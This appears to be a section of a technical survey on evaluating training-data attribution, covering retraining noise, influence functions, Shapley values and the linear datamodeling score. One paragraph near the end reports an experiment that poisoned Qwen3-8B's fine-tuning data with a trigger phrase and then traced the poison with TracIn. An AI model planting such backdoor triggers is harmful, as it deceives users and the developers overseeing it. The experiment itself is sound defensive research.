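The 2,550 runs were feasible because each was short. Each run made three passes over 1,024 sequences of 512 tokens, which is about 1.6 million tokens, or 4 billion for the whole test. The full WikiText-103 corpus that the researchers used in their other GPT2-small experiments has 232,585 sequences, 227 times as many, so the same test on it would take more than 900 billion tokens.

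A larger training set would probably also give a noisier reference, since one sequence in 232,585 usually matters less than one in 1,024. Let n be the number of training examples. As a rough guide, if influence falls as 1/n and the noise between runs stays the same, the number of runs needed grows with n². The length of each run also grows with n, so total compute grows with n³, and doubling the training set takes eight times as much compute. But the influence of some examples, such as the only passage that states a fact, may hardly shrink as the rest of the data grows.

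Each retraining run also takes more compute as models get larger. For models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, the LoRIF researchers used public checkpoints and did no retraining, citing limited resources. Almost no one has the resources to compute a leave-one-out reference for ordinary training examples at that scale.

### Explaining one particular model

Expected influence is an average over training runs, no matter how many seeds an evaluator uses, but a user who asks why a deployed model gave a dangerous answer is asking about the single run that produced that model.

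Nguyen and colleagues mention the option of treating the deployed model as fixed and only the retrained models as random. If M is the deployed model's measurement, the influence would then be M minus the average measurement without the example. We can split this into two parts:

M − E[without] = (M − E[with]) + (E[with] − E[without]).

The first part is the deployed run's chance deviation from the average for its recipe, and it is the same for every training example. The second part is the expected influence. If the deployed model is 0.02 above average, every example gets an extra 0.02, including examples that had no effect. The ranking is therefore the same as the ranking by expected influence, so holding the deployed model fixed doesn't make the explanation any more specific to it.

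A more direct approach, used for targets tied to one run, is to repeat the deployed model's training run without the example, keeping the same seed and batch order. The average over seeds is a good substitute if the difference between the runs with and without the example hardly varies from seed to seed. Nguyen and colleagues recommend relying on attribution only in such cases, where the same training data influence a prediction consistently.

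In other cases the average influence can be wrong for every model. Suppose that removing an example lowers the probability of the dangerous answer by 0.5 in 2% of runs and has no effect in the rest. The average influence is 0.01, which is far too small for the affected models and too large for the others.

Distributional influence doesn't solve this problem, because it compares two sets of outcomes without matching them by seed. Removing training data could change the answer in every run, from right to wrong in half and from wrong to right in the other half. The distribution of answers would stay the same, so the mean, variance and Wasserstein influences would all be zero, and only runs paired by seed would reveal the changes.

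Even then, the changes might have little to do with what the example contains. Panda and colleagues found that an image's high influence score became much lower when they moved the image slightly later in the training order by swapping it with another of the same class. If a trivial change to the batch order alters a model's answer as often as removing the example does, the removal shows that the answer was easily changed and gives no particular reason to attribute the change to that example.

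## Which counterfactual the reference describes

Enough training runs can make a reference very precise, but an accurate method will still give different values if it estimates the effect of a different change. For example, retraining from scratch without a passage can give a different result from training the finished model a little further without it, even when both are done correctly.

### Three choices behind every influence

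Li and colleagues specify an influence by three choices:

- Behaviour: the measurement, such as the loss on a query or a logit.
- Intervention: what happens to the training example, such as removing it or giving it more weight.
- Counterfactual training process: how the intervention leads to a new model, such as retraining from scratch or taking one extra gradient step.

Leave-one-out describes the effect of removing a training example and fully retraining the model. Influence functions describe the effect of slightly changing an example's weight and re-optimising close to the finished model. Changing any of the three choices changes the target quantity.

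To see how much the choices matter, Li and colleagues used a regularised logistic regression trained on 20,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They could compute this model's influences to high precision, and its loss is strongly convex, so retraining adds no noise. For each of 1,000 queries, they ranked 1,000 training examples under two specifications that differed in one choice, then computed Kendall's correlation between the rankings.

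| Choice varied | Quantities compared | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 |
| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 |
| Behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.408 |
| Intervention | Removal and an extra weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 |
| Intervention | Removal and an extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 |
| Training process | One gradient step and five steps | 0.957 |
| Training process | One gradient step and re-optimisation | 0.043 |

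The soft margin is the log-odds of the correct class. It rises whenever the loss falls, so the two must rank examples identically. The hard margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. The correct class's logit alone ignores the other classes, so it can rise while that class's probability falls. If an example raises the correct class's logit from 2 to 2.5 and the only other class's logit from 1 to 2, the correct class's probability falls from 0.73 to 0.62.

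The larger extra weight is a drastic change. If the training loss is an average over the 20,000 images, as is usual, adding 0.1 of one image's loss is like adding 2,000 copies of that image. With the smallest weight, the ranking is almost the same as for removal, but the signs agree for only 78% of examples. Shifting all examples' values by the same amount would produce this pattern, because it can change signs but not the order.

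The rankings from one step and from re-optimisation are almost unrelated overall, with a correlation of 0.043. They agree more at the top, where the highest-ranked 5% of examples under each overlap by 38%.

A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 gave similar results for behaviour and training process. For intervention, agreement between removing an example and giving it extra weight was close to zero. The choice of intervention is unlikely to explain this, because removing an example and slightly upweighting it should have nearly opposite effects. The re-optimised networks probably converged to slightly different solutions for other reasons.

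### Choosing what to measure

Most methods use the loss on the query as the measurement by default. Li and colleagues tested this choice on 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They gave a fifth of the images wrong labels, then ranked all 45,000 by estimated harm to 5,000 images with verified labels. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every mislabeled image ranks ahead of every correctly labeled one and about 0.2 for a random ranking.

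| Method | Loss | Logit | Hard margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |
| LiSSA, a version of influence functions | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |

Removing the 10% of images that TracIn ranked most harmful and then retraining raised test accuracy by 3.20 percentage points with the logit and 1.06 with the loss.

These results are a good reason not to default to the loss, but they don't show that the logit is a better target, since switching to it made LiSSA worse. Some of TracIn's gain may also come from a smaller approximation error. In the logistic regression experiment, first-order estimates became less accurate as the step grew, except for estimates of the logit, which is linear in that model's parameters. It is unclear whether the same holds for the deeper network used here.

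The choice of measurement is easier to justify in advance when the behaviour has distinct parts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model, on 5,000 school science questions, of which 500 had wrong answers and another 500 had explanations taken from other questions. Four gradient-based methods found the wrong answers with areas under the curve of 0.64 to 0.94 when the measurement was the answer's logit or margin, but only 0.11 to 0.13 when it was the loss on the explanation. The explanation loss worked better for finding the mismatched explanations, where gradient similarity reached 0.596, compared with 0.242 using the answer margin.

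### Five gaps between influence functions and retraining

Influence functions and leave-one-out retraining differ in more than the size of the change in weight. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, from 2022, splits the difference between them into five parts:

1. Warm start: retraining begins from random parameters and may reach a different solution, while the influence function describes one near the finished parameters.
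2. Proximity: damping, which makes the Hessian invertible, has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the finished parameters.
3. Non-convergence: developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so training further without an example changes the model partly just because it is further training.
4. Linearisation: the formula follows a straight line where the true response curves.
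5. Solver: software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

Only linearisation and the solver introduce errors in the usual sense. The warm start, damping and non-convergence change the target. The researchers therefore defined a target that already includes these three changes, the proximal Bregman response function. It gives the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) Σⱼ D(ŷⱼ(θ), ŷⱼ(θˢ)) − (1/n) L(zᵢ, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²,

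where θˢ is the finished model, ŷⱼ(θ) is the prediction for training example j, and λ is the damping. D is the Bregman divergence, which for squared error is just the squared difference between the new prediction and the old one. The first term therefore holds the predictions on the training data where they were, whether or not they were right. The second makes the model do worse on zᵢ, and the third keeps the parameters close to θˢ. To get a reference value, an evaluator starts from θˢ, minimises this expression by gradient descent, and compares the measurement before and after.

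The toy dataset of 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows how far apart the targets can be. Suppose gradient descent starts at 0 and stops at 1, a quarter of the way to the mean of 4. Each influence below is an exact value for the 10:

| Target | With the 10 | Without it | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same training from 0, again stopping a quarter of the way | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Training on from 1 to convergence without the 10 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
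| Proximal Bregman response without damping | 1 | −2 | 3 |

The −1 has the wrong sign because the extra training raises θ by more than the removal lowers it. The influence function at θ = 1 gives 2.25, which is three quarters of 3. Leverage explains the shortfall, as in the earlier example.

The researchers compared these targets on models ranging from logistic regression to a two-layer transformer, removing 20 random training examples one at a time. In all the neural networks, the three changes of target contributed more to the disagreement than linearisation and the solver did. The table gives Spearman correlations between influence functions and each reference on MNIST:

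| Network | Retraining from scratch | Training on from the finished model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The last column is strong evidence that influence functions estimate a definite quantity in these networks. The first column is less informative, because with 20 removals two unrelated rankings would often correlate at 0.3 or more in either direction, and a single retraining per removal does not average out the noise in the reference.

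### How long an influence stays predictable

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, examined five assumptions behind influence functions and found ways around four of them, including convexity. The remaining one is that the parameters change in proportion to the change in an example's weight. They proved that two training runs that differ by a weight of ε end up at most

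C ε S (1 + exp(2AS))

apart. S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, C limits how much the reweighted example changes the gradient, and A limits how steeply the loss and its gradient can vary. The exponential means that even a tiny difference can become large if training continues long enough.

The actual drift could be slower than this upper bound, so they measured it in BERT and a ResNet image classifier, keeping the batch order and all other random choices the same across runs. The distance between runs grew exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly.

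They also reduced the weight of 32 training examples one at a time and compared the predicted and actual changes in loss on 16 test examples. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few further steps and then fell quickly to around zero. For the ResNet, it was never as high and declined steadily.

Schioppa and colleagues conclude that evaluating influence functions by retraining from scratch is incorrect, and that evaluators should use a limited number of fine-tuning steps instead. This conclusion is sound for predicting a single run but may be too strong for averages. Two runs can diverge unpredictably while the average over many seeds still shifts predictably, as it did in the concrete-strength experiment by Mlodozeniec and colleagues. That experiment used unrolled differentiation, so it does not show whether influence functions would do as well.

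### Further training from the final weights

Many people who want to attribute a model's behaviour did not train it. They may have downloaded the weights and have the data, but not the training code or any earlier checkpoints. For such cases, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose measuring how sensitive the finished model is to an example instead of what the example contributed during training.

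Their reference starts from the final parameters θ and trains further, with and without the example:

influence of zᵢ = E[f(θ + Δ(S, ξ)) − f(θ + Δ(S∖{zᵢ}, ξ))].

Δ is the change in parameters from further training, and E averages over its random choices ξ. Further training always starts from the final weights and can use a different algorithm from the original one. Both models in the comparison get the same extra training, which deals with the non-convergence problem. In the toy example, further training to convergence gives 4 with the 10 and 2 without it, so the influence is 2, which differs from the earlier values for the same example.

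Wei and colleagues computed references for small networks on four tabular datasets, a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and BERT on film reviews. They sampled 50 or 100 training examples per dataset and averaged over 100 seeds, though 10 or 20 seeds gave most of the benefit. On some datasets, subtracting the full-data result left a bias that varied between epochs, so in the main experiments they subtracted the average result over the sampled removals. The resulting scores show whether an example matters more or less than the average sampled example, so their sign no longer indicates whether the example helped.

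The best method depended on how long further training lasted. Plain products of gradients agreed well with the reference at first, then less and less. Influence functions agreed more steadily but never reached the same peak. An evaluator can therefore change which method wins by choosing when to stop training, and the definition doesn't specify the right stopping point. All methods agreed with the reference much less on the images and film reviews than on the tabular data.

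Sensitivity can also miss what a user wants to know. A model may have learned a fact from a single passage and now predict that passage almost perfectly. The passage's gradient is then close to zero, so briefly continuing training without it changes very little, even though leaving it out from the start would have kept the model from learning the fact.

### Repeating the run without one update

Developers who saved a full record of training can measure an example's contribution to their particular model. They repeat the run with the same initial parameters, batches and learning rates, but leave the example out of the update at one step s. If θ is the original final model and θ′ is the final model from the repeated run, the trajectory-specific leave-one-out influence is f(θ) − f(θ′). It measures the effect of using the example at step s only, so an example that appears in ten epochs has ten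 such influences.

Unrolled differentiation estimates this influence without repeating the run. For ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD),

influence ≈ −ηₛ ∇f(θ) · [∏ₜ (I − ηₜHₜ)] · ∇L(zᵢ, θₛ),

where the product runs over the steps after s, ηₜ is the learning rate at step t, and Hₜ is the Hessian of that step's batch loss. The factors in brackets carry the effect of the update forward through the rest of training. If each of 20 later steps shrinks a change by 10%, only 12% of it remains at the end, but if each step enlarges it by 10%, it becomes 6.7 times as large. TracIn leaves these factors out, and Schioppa and colleagues criticise it for adding up the steps as if earlier updates did not affect later ones.

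Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, computed reference values by actual retraining and looked for the sources of error. The largest mismatch between the formula and the training procedure was the optimiser. Developers usually train large models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately, but existing formulas assume SGD. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared Spearman correlations with the reference at several learning rates:

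| Model | SGD formula, highest rate | AdamW formula, highest rate | SGD formula, lowest rate | AdamW formula, lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network on MNIST | 0.075 | 0.205 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2 | 0.372 | 0.734 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.156 | 0.276 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Both runs make the same random choices, so seed noise can't explain the low figures, and Deng and colleagues found that rounding errors and other hardware effects were small. Most of the remaining error came from using a linear approximation over a long run. This error grew with the learning rate and the number of training steps after the example, much as the analysis by Schioppa and colleagues suggests. Matching the target therefore did not make the estimates accurate at higher learning rates.

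### Shapley values from a single run

The usual Shapley value describes a training algorithm, averaged over subsets that nobody used to train the final model. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* introduces In-Run Data Shapley, which divides up what happened at each step of the actual run. At step t, the players are the examples in the batch, and the utility of a subset T is the change in the measurement if only those examples had contributed to the update:

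vₜ(T) = f(θₜ − ηₜ Σ ∇L(z, θₜ)) − f(θₜ),

where the sum runs over the examples z in T. An example's total value is the sum of its Shapley values over all the steps that used it.

Exact reference values require every subset of each batch, or 65,536 partial updates for a batch of 16, but each is only a single step from saved parameters. The paper avoids even this by approximating the change in f. To first order, an example's value at step t is −ηₜ ∇f · ∇L(zᵢ), so the total is an idealised version of TracIn that uses every step. The second-order version adds

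(ηₜ²/2) ∇L(zᵢ) · H_f · Σⱼ ∇L(zⱼ),

where H_f is the Hessian of the measurement and the sum runs over the batch. This term accounts for overlap between examples.

Suppose the query loss is (θ − 1)², θ starts at 0, and a batch holds two identical examples that each move θ by 0.5. Together they lower the loss from 1 to 0. The first-order formula assigns each example a credit of 1, for a total of 2, which is twice the actual decrease. The second-order formula assigns each the correct credit of 0.5.

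The overlap term covers only examples in the same batch. Suppose the two copies arrive in successive batches, have the same loss as the query, and the learning rate is 0.25. The first copy moves θ from 0 to 0.5, and the second moves it from 0.5 to 0.75. The first copy then gets credit for lowering the loss by 0.75 and the second for only 0.19. This difference accurately describes the run, but paying the copies' owners according to it would reward one of them for a random batch order.

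In-Run Data Shapley starts every step from the parameters that the full data produced, so the utility of a subset never describes a model trained on that subset alone. An example also gets no credit for making later examples more useful. Still, the values helped with data selection. About 16% of the text in the Pile, a curated pretraining dataset, had negative values, and GPT-2 learned faster without it.

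### When removal changes the later data

All these targets keep the other training data the same, but in reinforcement learning, as noted earlier, a removal also changes what the model collects next. Rege distinguishes two targets for such systems. Replay influence pushes the altered learner through the data that the original learner collected. Interventional influence keeps everything up to the experience fixed and then lets the altered learner collect new data. Rege proves that

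interventional influence = expected replay influence + Σ (change in probability of c) × F(c),

where the sum runs over every possible sequence c of later data, F(c) is the final result after that sequence, and the change is the rate at which the sequence becomes more likely as the experience gains weight.

Suppose a program learns to choose between two slot machines, of which B pays better. It tries B once and wins nothing. If the later data stay the same, this result lowers its final probability of choosing B by 0.1, so the replay influence is −0.1. But the unexpected result also raises the probability that the program tests B again from 0.5 to 0.9, and another test raises the final probability of choosing B by 0.5. The interventional influence includes this effect, so it is −0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. Rege proves that the two influences can have opposite signs even in a problem with only two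 rounds.

Better replay data can't eliminate the gap in general, because two environments can give identical results for every fixed sequence of data and still respond differently to a changed learner. The logged data are enough if the learner affects later data only through its own actions, the analyst knows the probabilities of those actions, and the original learner could have produced every sequence the altered one might. The analyst can then reweight each logged sequence by how much more or less likely the altered learner is to produce it than the original. The gap also becomes small when the learning rate is low and the policy keeps the probability of every action well above zero.

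*RL-IF* describes a leave-one-out target for reinforcement learning in which removal also changes the later data, and an estimator that can include or ignore this change. In the FrozenLake test described earlier, the full estimator had a mean correlation of 0.687, and the version without the term for new data had 0.461, below TracIn. Comparing these two versions tests the term more directly than comparing the full estimator with TracIn, but the standard error on 0.461 is 0.161, so the term's benefit remains uncertain.

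On two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, the term made almost no difference. The full and reduced estimators scored 0.192 and 0.191 on Ant, and both scored 0.218 on HalfCheetah, when judged by the effects of removing groups of 4,096 records. The FrozenLake experiment used a learning rate 50 times as high, which fits Rege's result about low learning rates, although the environments differ in other ways. Replay may often be good enough, but an evaluator can't assume that it is.

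The measured effect of an experience also depends on the length of time covered. On LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, some experiences seemed harmful when measured over a short period but turned out to be beneficial over several rounds of training.

### Agreement by construction

The fairest way to test an approximation is to compare its scores with the quantity they are meant to approximate. A developer choosing between two ways of inverting the Hessian learns little from comparing each with retraining if most of the disagreement comes from the warm start. Using the proximal Bregman response function as the reference instead removes that source of disagreement.

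It also makes success easier, because each change to the target brought it closer to the formula. Wei and colleagues object that the target's unusual objective is tailored to influence functions, and they present further training as a more generic reference. But further training also favours some methods. After a single step on the full dataset, the difference between training with and without an example is approximately a product of gradients, so gradient products are bound to do well. Representation similarity, as noted earlier, exactly equals the effect of an artificial training step, so it would score perfectly against a reference built from that step.

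A high correlation with a matching target is therefore useful only if the target tracks what the user wants to know. For the multilayer perceptron on MNIST, influence functions had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the proximal Bregman response and 0.01 with retraining from scratch. If both figures come from the same removals, the correlation between the two references can't exceed about 0.15. Noise in the retrained models may partly explain the low correlation with retraining, so the comparison would be worth repeating with many seeds. As it stands, the 0.99 correlation is of almost no use for predicting the effect of retraining this network.

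The 2022 paper argues that most uses of influence functions don't require exact retraining effects. This is reasonable for someone about to fine-tune a downloaded model, who wants to know how it will respond to further training and can therefore use a reference that starts from the trained model. But a data owner asking what would have happened without their text needs a reference that goes back to the start of training.

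When the user wants a particular outcome, an evaluator can test for it directly. Li and colleagues planted 500 poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data for Qwen3-8B, so that a trigger phrase in a certain context produced a chosen wrong answer on 80.9% of prompts. Removing the tenth of the data that TracIn ranked highest, measured by the answer's logit, lowered this rate to 5.3%, close to the 5.0% reached by removing all the poisoned examples. But the scores were good only when the queries had both the trigger and the right context and the target was the wrong answer. With other combinations, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.872 to at most 0.309, so a developer would need to know what triggers the behaviour before using these scores to find its cause.

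## Testing scores on groups of removed examples

Removing one ordinary example usually has an effect too small to measure without hundreds of runs. Evaluators therefore often remove many examples at once and check whether the attribution scores predict the result. Removing a tenth of the fine-tuning data changed Qwen3-8B's answers on about three quarters of the prompts, far more than changing the seed is likely to.

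### Why a group's effect is easier to see

Suppose that influences simply add up, and that an evaluator trains on random subsets that each keep a fraction α of the n training examples. If the influences have a standard deviation of σ, the expected measurement varies between subsets with a variance of

α(1 − α) n σ².

This variance is largest, at nσ²/4, when each subset keeps half of the data. It is about σ² when each subset lacks only one example. Using random halves therefore increases the variance that the scores have to explain by a factor of about n/4, while the noise between runs stays roughly the same.

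In the invented leave-one-out example, the noise had 400 times the variance of the influences. Removing random halves of 1,000 training examples lowers that ratio to 1.6. With one run per subset, a perfect method could then reach a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.05 for single removals.

### Predicting the result of training on a subset

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, asked whether one can predict a model's output from nothing more than the list of examples it trained on. They trained many networks on random subsets and fitted a linear formula for each query:

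predicted measurement for subset T = b + Σ wᵢ,

where the sum runs over the examples in T and b is a constant. They then tested the formula on subsets it had not been fitted to. For each of these they trained 100 networks and averaged the margin, a measure of how strongly the network favours the correct class. The predictions matched the averages almost perfectly. The correlation was also strong for individual queries, so it did not arise merely because some queries are easier than others. This is a surprising result, because training takes hundreds of steps on a non-convex loss.

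If subsets include each example independently with probability 1/2, the best-fitting weight wᵢ is the average measurement over subsets that contain zᵢ minus the average over subsets that lack it. This difference is the Banzhaf value, so a datamodel's weight estimates what an example adds to a random half of the data, rather than what the full dataset would lose without it.

### The linear datamodeling score

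Fitting an accurate datamodel takes far too many training runs for most purposes, but the same kind of check works for scores that come from a faster method. Park and colleagues, in the paper that introduced TRAK, turned it into the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Bae and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. Draw M random subsets of the training data, each containing a fraction α of the examples.
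2. Train R models on each subset with different seeds, and average their measurements for the query.
3. For each subset, add up the method's scores for the examples in it.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the M sums and the M averages.
5. Repeat for many queries and average the correlations.

This takes M × R training runs. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets and between 5 and 100 runs per subset, depending on the task. Training the models takes a lot of compute, but the same models can be reused for every query and every method. For instance, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) evaluates a new gradient compression method using 100 half-size subsets of WikiText-2 and retraining losses that another project had already published.

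The four-example table from the first section shows what the LDS rewards. The true influences were 10, 3, 2 and 1 for examples A to D. Method 1 scored them 4, 3, 1 and 2, and method 2 scored them 3, 4, 2 and 1. If the influences add up, the six possible halves give:

| Examples in the subset | Sum of true influences | Sum for method 1 | Sum for method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 13 | 7 | 7 |
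| A and C | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| A and D | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| B and C | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| B and D | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| C and D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Over individual examples, both methods had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 with the true influences. Over subsets, method 1 scored 0.81 and method 2 only 0.64, because method 2 gave too low a score to the one example that dominates the sums.

The Pearson correlations over the six subsets are 0.82 and 0.44, the same as over the four examples. The correlation over subsets always equals the correlation over examples when influences add up and all subsets of a given size count equally. So although the LDS ranks subsets, it behaves more like a Pearson correlation over examples than a Spearman one. A method can score well by getting the large influences right, even if it puts thousands of tiny ones in the wrong order.

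### From random halves to single removals

Leave-one-out is the extreme case of the LDS, in which each subset lacks only one example. A subset's sum of scores is then the total for the whole dataset minus the missing example's score, and its expected measurement is the full-data average minus the missing example's expected influence. The total and the full-data average are the same for every subset, so correlating the sums with the expected measurements is the same as correlating the scores with the expected leave-one-out influences.

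Bae and colleagues varied the fraction of data that each subset kept. The ranking of the methods usually changed little, but every method's correlation dropped sharply when only one example was removed. Retraining noise would produce such a drop even for perfect scores, since the variance to be explained falls by a factor of about n/4 between random halves and single removals. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the methods fail on single examples, but high correlations on random halves don't show that they succeed on single examples either.

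One reason is redundancy. Exact copies have almost no leave-one-out influence, but a random half of the data often includes only one of them, and that copy then affects the trained model. A method that gives both copies a substantial score can therefore do well on the LDS and still wrongly predict that removing one copy from the full dataset would make the model worse.

Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) show this happening in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*. They trained small transformers on random selections from 24 groups of examples and tested whether the models could chain simple arithmetic relations. Each query depended on two relations that the models had to learn from the selected groups, and three interchangeable groups taught each relation. They then fitted several kinds of datamodel to 1,024 selections and measured how well each kind predicted the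 results for new selections.

A linear datamodel predicted outcomes on random selections better than a formula that used only the number of groups. Its squared error was 0.67 of the variance in the outcomes, compared with 0.92 for the formula. But the datamodel did worse when the researchers removed one group from the full dataset. Its typical error in predicting the change in log-probability was 1.18, about twice the formula's 0.56. The datamodel had learned that each group helps in a random half of the data, but a model trained on the full dataset could still learn the same relation from two other groups.

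### How few seeds lower the score

Random halves reduce the effect of retraining noise but do not eliminate it, and Vary and colleagues measured how much remains. The relation given earlier for leave-one-out also applies here, so a noise-free Pearson correlation of ρ falls to ρ/√(1 + λ/R) with R runs per subset. Here λ is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance of the expected measurement between subsets.

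They trained models on random halves of three datasets and estimated λ for each query. The median λ was 3.43 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2, and 0.19 for BERT on QNLI, a question-answering task. The CIFAR-10 models started from random parameters, while the two language models started from a fixed pretrained checkpoint, which probably explains much of the gap.

At λ = 3.43, a method with a noise-free correlation of 0.50 would score 0.50/√4.43, or about 0.24, with one seed per subset. Five seeds would raise this to 0.50/√1.686, or 0.385. The same method would appear much better on the other two tasks:

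| Task | Median λ | One seed | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.385 | 0.46 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.495 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Training on more subsets does not correct this. It makes the estimate settle more precisely on the wrong number.

Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare. *LoRIF* reports 0.394 for EK-FAC on GPT-2 with WikiText-103, while Vary and colleagues report 0.464 with WikiText-2 and scores averaged over ten models. Because the setups differ, the gap doesn't show that one implementation is more accurate. Comparisons on one set of retrained models are much safer, since for any given query the noise shrinks every method's correlation by the same factor. A paper that reports an LDS should also report the number of seeds and an estimate of λ.

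The attribution scores contain noise too, because gradients differ between trained models. Bae and colleagues found that averaging scores over ten models improved the LDS considerably for TRAK, influence functions and SOURCE. Vary and colleagues could usually predict the benefit of a larger ensemble from two models, with errors below 0.01. Noise in the scores makes them worse for anyone who computes them from a single model, whereas noise in the reference only makes a method look worse than it is.

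### Correcting the score

With at least two runs per subset, an evaluator can estimate the retraining noise and remove its effect. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise variance by computing the variance between runs on each subset and averaging it over subsets. They divide this by R, the number of runs per subset, and subtract the result from the variance of the subset averages. The difference estimates the variance of the expected measurement, and they use it in place of the inflated variance when computing the correlation.

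For example, suppose the expected measurement on CIFAR-10 has a variance of 1 between subsets, which makes the noise variance 3.43. With two runs per subset, the averages have a variance of 1 + 3.43/2 = 2.715. A noise-free correlation of 0.50 then appears as 0.30, and multiplying by √2.715 recovers 0.50.

Without the correction, an evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between more seeds, which reduce the bias, and more subsets, which reduce the random error. Vary and colleagues prove bounds under which halving the error takes eight times as many runs with plain averaging and four times as many with the correction. On CIFAR-10, correcting with two seeds left less bias than plain averaging over 20.

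Their headline saving, two to five times fewer retrainings, applies to the narrower task of reproducing the score that five seeds per subset would give, including the effect of the noise. They estimated that score from two seeds per subset. This helps when comparing a new method with published results that used five seeds, but on CIFAR-10 the five-seed score is well below the noise-free one.

The correction works only if the runs contain enough signal to estimate. In their experiments, Vary and colleagues set a floor on the corrected variance at a quarter of the observed variance, which keeps the estimate stable but leaves some of the bias when λ/R is above 3. With the λ of 400 in the invented leave-one-out example, that would happen with fewer than 134 seeds. Testing single removals therefore still takes many training runs, even with the corrected LDS.

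Too few subsets also bias the score. The average Spearman correlation from M subsets differs from its value over all possible subsets by

3(τ − ρₛ) / (M + 1),

where ρₛ is the true Spearman correlation and τ is the true Kendall correlation. Kendall's is usually closer to zero, so the estimate tends to be too low. If the sums and measurements follow a joint normal distribution with a Pearson correlation of 0.50, then ρₛ is 0.483 and τ is 0.333. The bias is about −0.09 with 4 subsets but only −0.004 with 100.

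A formula from 1948 removes this bias by combining the two sample correlations:

[(M + 1) × Spearman − 3 × Kendall] / (M − 2).

On CIFAR-10, estimates from 32 subsets with this formula were as accurate as estimates from 96 without it. Four subsets were enough to estimate TRAK's LDS with a typical error of 3.2%. That result relied on using 40 seeds per subset and averaging over 2,000 queries, which partly cancelled the random errors in individual queries. Four subsets would give almost no information about how well the scores work for any one query.

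All queries are evaluated with the same retrained models, so averaging over queries cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from those models. Bae and colleagues therefore computed their confidence intervals by resampling the subsets.

### When influences do not add up

The LDS compares a sum of scores with a real training run. *RL-IF* notes that this comparison assumes influences are approximately additive. A sum gives each example the same credit whatever else is in the training set, so it can't represent the combined effect of examples that duplicate each other or that only have an effect together.

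Two datasets of two files each show how much a sum can miss. The first is the earlier pair of images and labels, which are useless apart. The second is a pair of identical copies, either of which is enough. Suppose an attribution method gives each file a score of 1/2:

| Files in the training set | Utility, images and labels | Utility, two copies | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
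| First only | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These scores are the correct Shapley and Banzhaf values for both datasets. If all four subsets count equally, the sum of the scores in each subset has a Pearson correlation of 0.82 with the utility for both datasets, and no other pair of scores gives a higher correlation. Yet removing one file ruins the first model and doesn't harm the second, a difference the scores don't reflect. Wang and colleagues' theorem about Shapley values relies on the same loss of information.

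To capture such effects, Heidari and colleagues replace the sum with a tensor network. Their simplest version adds up several products. Each product has one factor for every group of training data, and the factor's value depends on whether that group is present. Another version, the tensor train, multiplies a chain of small matrices. Both can represent interactions among many groups without a separate parameter for each combination.

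In the 24-group experiment, the tensor networks predicted new selections far better than the linear datamodel did:

| Datamodel | Error after 512 selections | Error after 1,024 selections | Error when a whole relation is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| Pairs of groups | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

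The middle columns give squared error as a share of the variance in the outcomes. The last column gives the typical error, in log-probability, when the researchers removed all three groups that taught one relation. Doubling the number of selections hardly helped the linear datamodel, so its problem was the assumption of additivity rather than a shortage of data.

Heidari and colleagues designed this task to have strong interactions, and the advantage was smaller on more ordinary tasks. When they fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on selected facts about sport and music, the linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance in new outcomes, and a single tensor network explained 67%. On AG News, a news classification task, the tensor train estimated Banzhaf and Shapley values from 128 selections with only slightly lower errors than the linear datamodel, and simpler nonlinear datamodels did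 better over the full range of budgets. Ilyas and colleagues' near-perfect linear predictions also suggest that additivity can be a good approximation when a dataset has many examples that each matter little.

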